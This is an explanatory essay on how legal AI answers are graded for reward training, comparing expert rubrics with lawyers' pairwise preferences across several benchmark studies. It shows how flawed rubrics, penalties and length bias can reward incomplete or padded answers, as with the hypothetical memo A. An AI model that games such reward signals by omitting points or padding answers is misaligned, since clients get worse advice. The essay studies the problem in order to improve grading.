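When developers train a model on legal work, they have it write several answers to the same question and use each answer's score as a reward, which makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Lawyers don't have time to grade every answer, so a second model usually does most of the grading.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to use human judgement when there is no definite right answer. In one, people pick the better of two answers, and developers use many such choices to train a model that scores new answers. In the other, someone writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and a model checks each answer against it.

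A legal rubric lists what a model's answer to one task must include, much as a playbook lists what one type of contract must include. A grader who follows the rubric can penalise only the omissions that its author foresaw.

### Ten criteria and one unlisted point

Suppose Alder wants a memo on whether to sign Northgate's contract, and a lawyer writes a rubric with ten criteria. Four are worth 10 points each, four are worth 5 and two are worth 2, for a total of 64. The lawyer overlooked the operations manager's email in the papers, so no criterion mentions that Alder's current licence expires on 30 June. A model then writes three memos.

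| Memo | Criteria met | Mentions 30 June | Score | Score if the deadline were an eleventh criterion worth 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten | No | 64/64 = 100% | 64/74 = 86% |
| B | All but one 2-point criterion | Yes | 62/64 = 97% | 72/74 = 97% |
| C | All ten | Yes | 64/64 = 100% | 74/74 = 100% |

Memo A is the worst of the three for Alder, but it ties for the highest score. Training on these scores would make memos like A more likely and memos like B less likely because of a minor point.

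A memo can even lose points for raising an issue the rubric doesn't list. Legal rubrics often include deductions for irrelevant material, and a grader who doesn't see why the old system's licence matters might deduct 2 points from memo C for mentioning it. Memo A would then win outright, and the model would learn to leave the deadline out.

### How lawyers write the criteria

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 professionals in law and finance to write questions based on their own work, with a rubric for each. The 500 legal questions have 9,092 criteria between them. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, with a median of 17 for the legal questions, and each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10. An answer's score is

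sum of the weights of all criteria it meets / sum of the positive weights

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, such as discussing a tax provision that has nothing to do with the question.

The rubric writers were told to cover every aspect of a perfect response. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and may have added missing criteria. An independent expert then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and agreed with 93.9% of them. That rate is closer to a measure of precision than of recall, because the experts judged the criteria they were shown and could agree with all 17 on a rubric that needed an eighteenth.

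Akyürek and colleagues also had models and pairs of experts apply the rubrics to the same answers on 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement averaged 0.603 between OpenAI's o4-mini and the experts, and 0.589 between the experts themselves. The model seems able to replace an expert at applying a rubric. Because all the graders used the same rubrics, the test could not show whether o4-mini would notice what an expert would without a rubric.

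For *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 39 legal experts wrote about 12,500 criteria for 850 questions on Chinese law. For each type of task, they first agreed on what a good answer should do, then wrote criteria for the individual cases. A case analysis has about 14 criteria on average and a drafting task about 23. Each question took around three hours, for roughly 2,550 hours in total.

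To choose an AI grader, the researchers had three experts grade a sample of answers and compared their scores with those of three models. Gemini 3.0 Pro's scores matched the experts' best overall, with correlations of 0.81 for case analysis, 0.72 for drafting and 0.86 for consultations. GPT-5.1's correlations were about as high for the first two but only 0.47 for consultations, so a grader that works for one legal task may be unreliable on another.

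The consultation questions test quite directly whether a model can find omissions. The experts rewrote real court judgments as clients' accounts, leaving out facts that would affect the outcome, and the model has to ask for those facts. In one case it earns three points for asking whether a woman personally signed the contract for a loan of 50,000 yuan. It doesn't see the scoring criteria, and it can lose points for vague questions about whether the client is hiding something. GPT-5.2 earned 79.6% of the available points and GPT-4o earned 47.9%.

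A rubric can therefore reward a model for noticing omissions if the rubric's author knows what is missing. These experts knew because they had removed the facts themselves. A model that asked about an important fact they had not considered would get no credit, just as a model in Shin's test of XLaw-JP got no credit for a sound point outside the official commentary.

### Consistency and its price

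Expert readers without a rubric can give the same work very different marks. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a German study in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 practice exams with a model solution but no points scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average.

Nagl also cites a 1968 study of 17 American law professors who graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. The standard formula for averaging k graders, each with reliability r, gives the same result:

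k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) ≈ 0.96

Paying 17 law professors to grade every answer in a training run would be too expensive. Rubrics are a cheaper way to reduce noise in the grades, and Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the specific task improves agreement between AI and human graders more than anything else.

But a consistent grader may reject the same good answers every time. German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong, even if it differs from their own. Nagl found no study that had tested AI graders on such solutions. Shi and colleagues published case-analysis rubrics, some of which award points for reasoning only if the steps come in a set order. That makes sense when the second step depends on the first, but a lawyer who reached the same conclusion by another sound route could lose most of the marks.

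Nagl thinks the evidence supports using AI graders with rubrics for practice feedback and benchmarks. When a grade counts, Nagl would have an examiner read every script, with the AI grader suggesting marks and flagging solutions the rubric did not anticipate.

### Whether models can write the rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, gives the "prohibitive cost" of expert rubrics as the main reason for having models write them. If models could write rubrics as complete as an expert's, developers would need an expert only to check the results.

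Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested this on due-diligence tasks from the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark. One task, very similar to Alder's, is to write a memo on a supplier's draft services agreement, using documents that include a health-privacy agreement and internal emails. Its expert rubric has 73 criteria.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol propose criteria from the instructions and documents, without seeing the expert rubric. It searched in several ways, including working through the contract provision by provision, following each company or person from document to document, and taking individual facts from the papers and checking whether the finished memo should reflect them. The last method could have led it from the manager's email to the 30 June deadline.

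On four tasks that the researchers had not used to develop the method, the full pool of proposed criteria covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. Adding a new way of searching raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5. Varying how a model searches is therefore probably a better way to find omissions than repeating the same request.

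The pool was too large to use as a rubric, so the researchers ranked the proposed criteria and kept the top 60. These covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria, because the ranking left out many that the model had proposed. When the researchers instead used the expert rubric to choose 60 from the same pool, they covered the full 87.6%. For an expert rubric of 65 criteria, that means covering about 57 instead of about 23.

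The ranking method crudely favoured criteria that closely resembled others in the pool, on the theory that a point the model kept raising was probably important. Karkehabadi and colleagues recognise that this can put a rare but important point near the bottom, and many serious omissions are rare points. Asking a strong model to judge importance directly might work much better. The test also covered only four tasks, and the model that wrote the criteria decided which ones matched the experts'. The experts' rubrics may have had gaps, and a proposed criterion that filled one would have counted as a miss.

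Another way to save experts' time is to use the same general criteria for every task. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had models draft contract clauses and graded the drafts on nine dimensions. One of these, "Necessity and Completeness", covers whether a clause has the exceptions, notice procedures and remedies it needs. Each dimension gets a severity score from 1 (ready to use) to 5, and the clause's final score is its worst one. A clause that scores 5 on completeness and 1 on the other eight dimensions therefore gets a 5, whereas an average of 1.4 would make it look nearly ready to use.

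Taking the worst score keeps a serious omission from disappearing into an average, and developers could do this with any rubric. But a general criterion relies on the grader's expertise. One clause capped a provider's liability at the fees paid, without the usual exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. Almost anyone could find the gap with a criterion that named the three exceptions, but a grader given only the word "completeness" must already know that they belong there. The graders in this study were three fairly small models, and people checked about 10% of the results. If a model misses the gap, it will score the clause 1 for completeness, and taking the worst score will not help.

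### Rubric scores against preferences

Lawyers may recognise good work that a rubric fails to reward. Yang and colleagues tested this on 30 tasks from a benchmark by Harvey, such as rewriting an indemnity clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for a first meeting with a client. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers, with instructions to make them "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including completeness, precision and judgement. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience evaluated the answers. A lawyer scored the three answers to one task with Harvey's expert-written rubric, and for the next task chose the better answer in each pair. In all, they gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

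| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the lawyer favoured the answer from the higher level (rubric ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation with the intended ranking after combining all lawyers' judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

An individual lawyer's preference was right only about two-thirds of the time, but combining many lawyers' preferences removes much of the noise. If 17 lawyers choose independently and each has a 67% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

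Combining rubric scores helped much less, because the lawyers all used the same criteria. When they scored answers from different levels on the same criterion, the answers, like memos A and C, earned equal points about three-quarters of the time. The better answer earned more points in 13% to 14% of comparisons and fewer in 10% to 12%.

Penalties added to the problem when GPT-5.4 did the grading. From the lowest level to the highest, the average answer earned 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for meeting criteria but lost 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points in penalties. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers scored lowest. Without the penalties, GPT-5.4 ranked the excellent answers above the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. A model trained on the original scores might have learned to write less thorough answers. Removing the penalties made little difference for the human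 graders.

Preferences also have a serious weakness, since the lawyers may have been partly rewarding length. The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. To test this, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker answer in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one. The same lawyers had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the rewrite, but preferred it only 43.7% of the time afterward.

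If the advantage of being longer is L and the advantage from everything else is Q, then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

These give an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. If both answers were the same length, the lawyers would prefer the excellent one about 57% of the time. That is a little above the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and only the first is adjusted for length. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer answer can cover more.

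Comparing pairs of answers had the smallest advantage over using rubrics among the most experienced lawyers. Those with at least 20 years in practice favoured the higher-level answer 55.7% of the time when comparing pairs and 50.6% when using rubrics. They may have been poor judges of these answers, or they may have valued something other than what Claude produced when told to be excellent.

All eight AI graders also did better when choosing between answers than when scoring them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level answer 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. But a program that always chose the longer answer would have scored 99.3%, so the model's higher score is weak evidence that it judges legal work better than lawyers do.

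The experiment is good evidence that expert-written rubrics can fail to separate better work from worse, but much weaker evidence that preferences reveal omissions. This is because completeness was only one of six things that varied, nobody removed a specific point from an answer, and a preference alone does not show why someone chose one answer over another.

### What a second answer reveals

In the Stanford comparison, experts often preferred an AI answer to another expert's. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked 16 contracts professors from 14 American law schools to answer the kinds of questions students bring to office hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could also consult the course's casebook, answered the same 40 questions. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, some between two AI answers, and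 chose the answer they would rather give a student.

The 16 reviewers preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and each of them preferred the AI answers on average. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. They tended to prefer longer answers, but length and other features of style explained only part of the AI tools' advantage.

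The professors were told to spend no more than about three minutes on an answer and to do no research, and a typical answer was around 90 words. With more time and research, they would presumably leave out less. The result is therefore poor evidence about long memos, though it does suggest that an AI answer is worth having alongside an expert's quick one.

Salinas and colleagues also found no clear sign that professors who wrote weaker answers were worse judges. Professors whose own answers often lost were about as responsive to the quality of other people's answers as those whose answers often won. This counts against the idea that judging an answer takes all the skill of writing one. But all 16 professors teach contract law, so even the weaker writers knew the subject, and they always had two answers to compare.

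Like a second draft of a contract, a second answer can reveal an omission that a reader would never have put on her own list. If the answers contain the sets of points D₁ and D₂, the comparison can show her what the first lacks and the second has:

R ∩ (D₂ \ D₁)

Comparing two answers does not reveal the required points that both omit. Suppose each answer omits four of 20 required points. If their omissions are unrelated, the second answer will include an average of 3.2 of the four points missing from the first. If the omissions have a correlation of 0.54, the figure Arbel and Hoffman found for models' errors in supplying hidden terms, that average falls to about 1.5.

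In training, both answers often come from the same model, so they may share even more gaps. Suppose 5% of a model's answers mention a certain point. In about 9.5% of random pairs, exactly one answer will mention it. If lawyers tend to prefer that answer, the reward will gradually come to favour the point, even if no one has written a criterion for it. But if none of the answers mention the point, comparing them can't train the reward to favour it.

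When both answers omit the same point, a lawyer who has to choose will still pick one, and training will reward it. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Salinas and colleagues allowed ties, but Salinas and colleagues let professors flag both answers as harmful, which at least records that the winner was bad. Developers could also ask what both answers left out, but they would again need a reader with her own list of what an answer should include.

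### Choosing a grader for the task

Rubrics suit tasks where an expert can say beforehand what the answer must contain and there are many answers to grade. Examples include due-diligence reports on contracts whose important clauses an expert has already found, and checks of data-processing agreements against the GDPR. The rubric then saves more time than it takes to write, and anyone who disagrees with a score can see which criterion produced it.

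Comparing answers is more useful when quality is a matter of degree, as with the persuasiveness of a brief or the tone of a letter to the other side. Developers who use comparisons to look for omissions should pair answers from different sources, such as a model and a lawyer, and ask the reader to name any point that only one answer includes.

An expert still needs to read the file and the answer, without being confined to a list, when the advice depends on a client's particular facts, when the kind of deal is unfamiliar, or when a lawyer has to vouch that nothing important is missing. The expert will be less consistent than a rubric and limited by what she knows, but she can raise problems that no criterion covers.

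Developers can combine these methods. A model could grade every answer with the rubric while an expert reads a sample of the highest-scoring answers without the rubric, because training will reinforce those answers. If she read memo A together with the manager's email and noticed the missing deadline, she could add it as the eleventh criterion, worth 10 points. Memo A's score would fall from 100% to 86%, and every later memo for Alder that left out the deadline would also lose those points.
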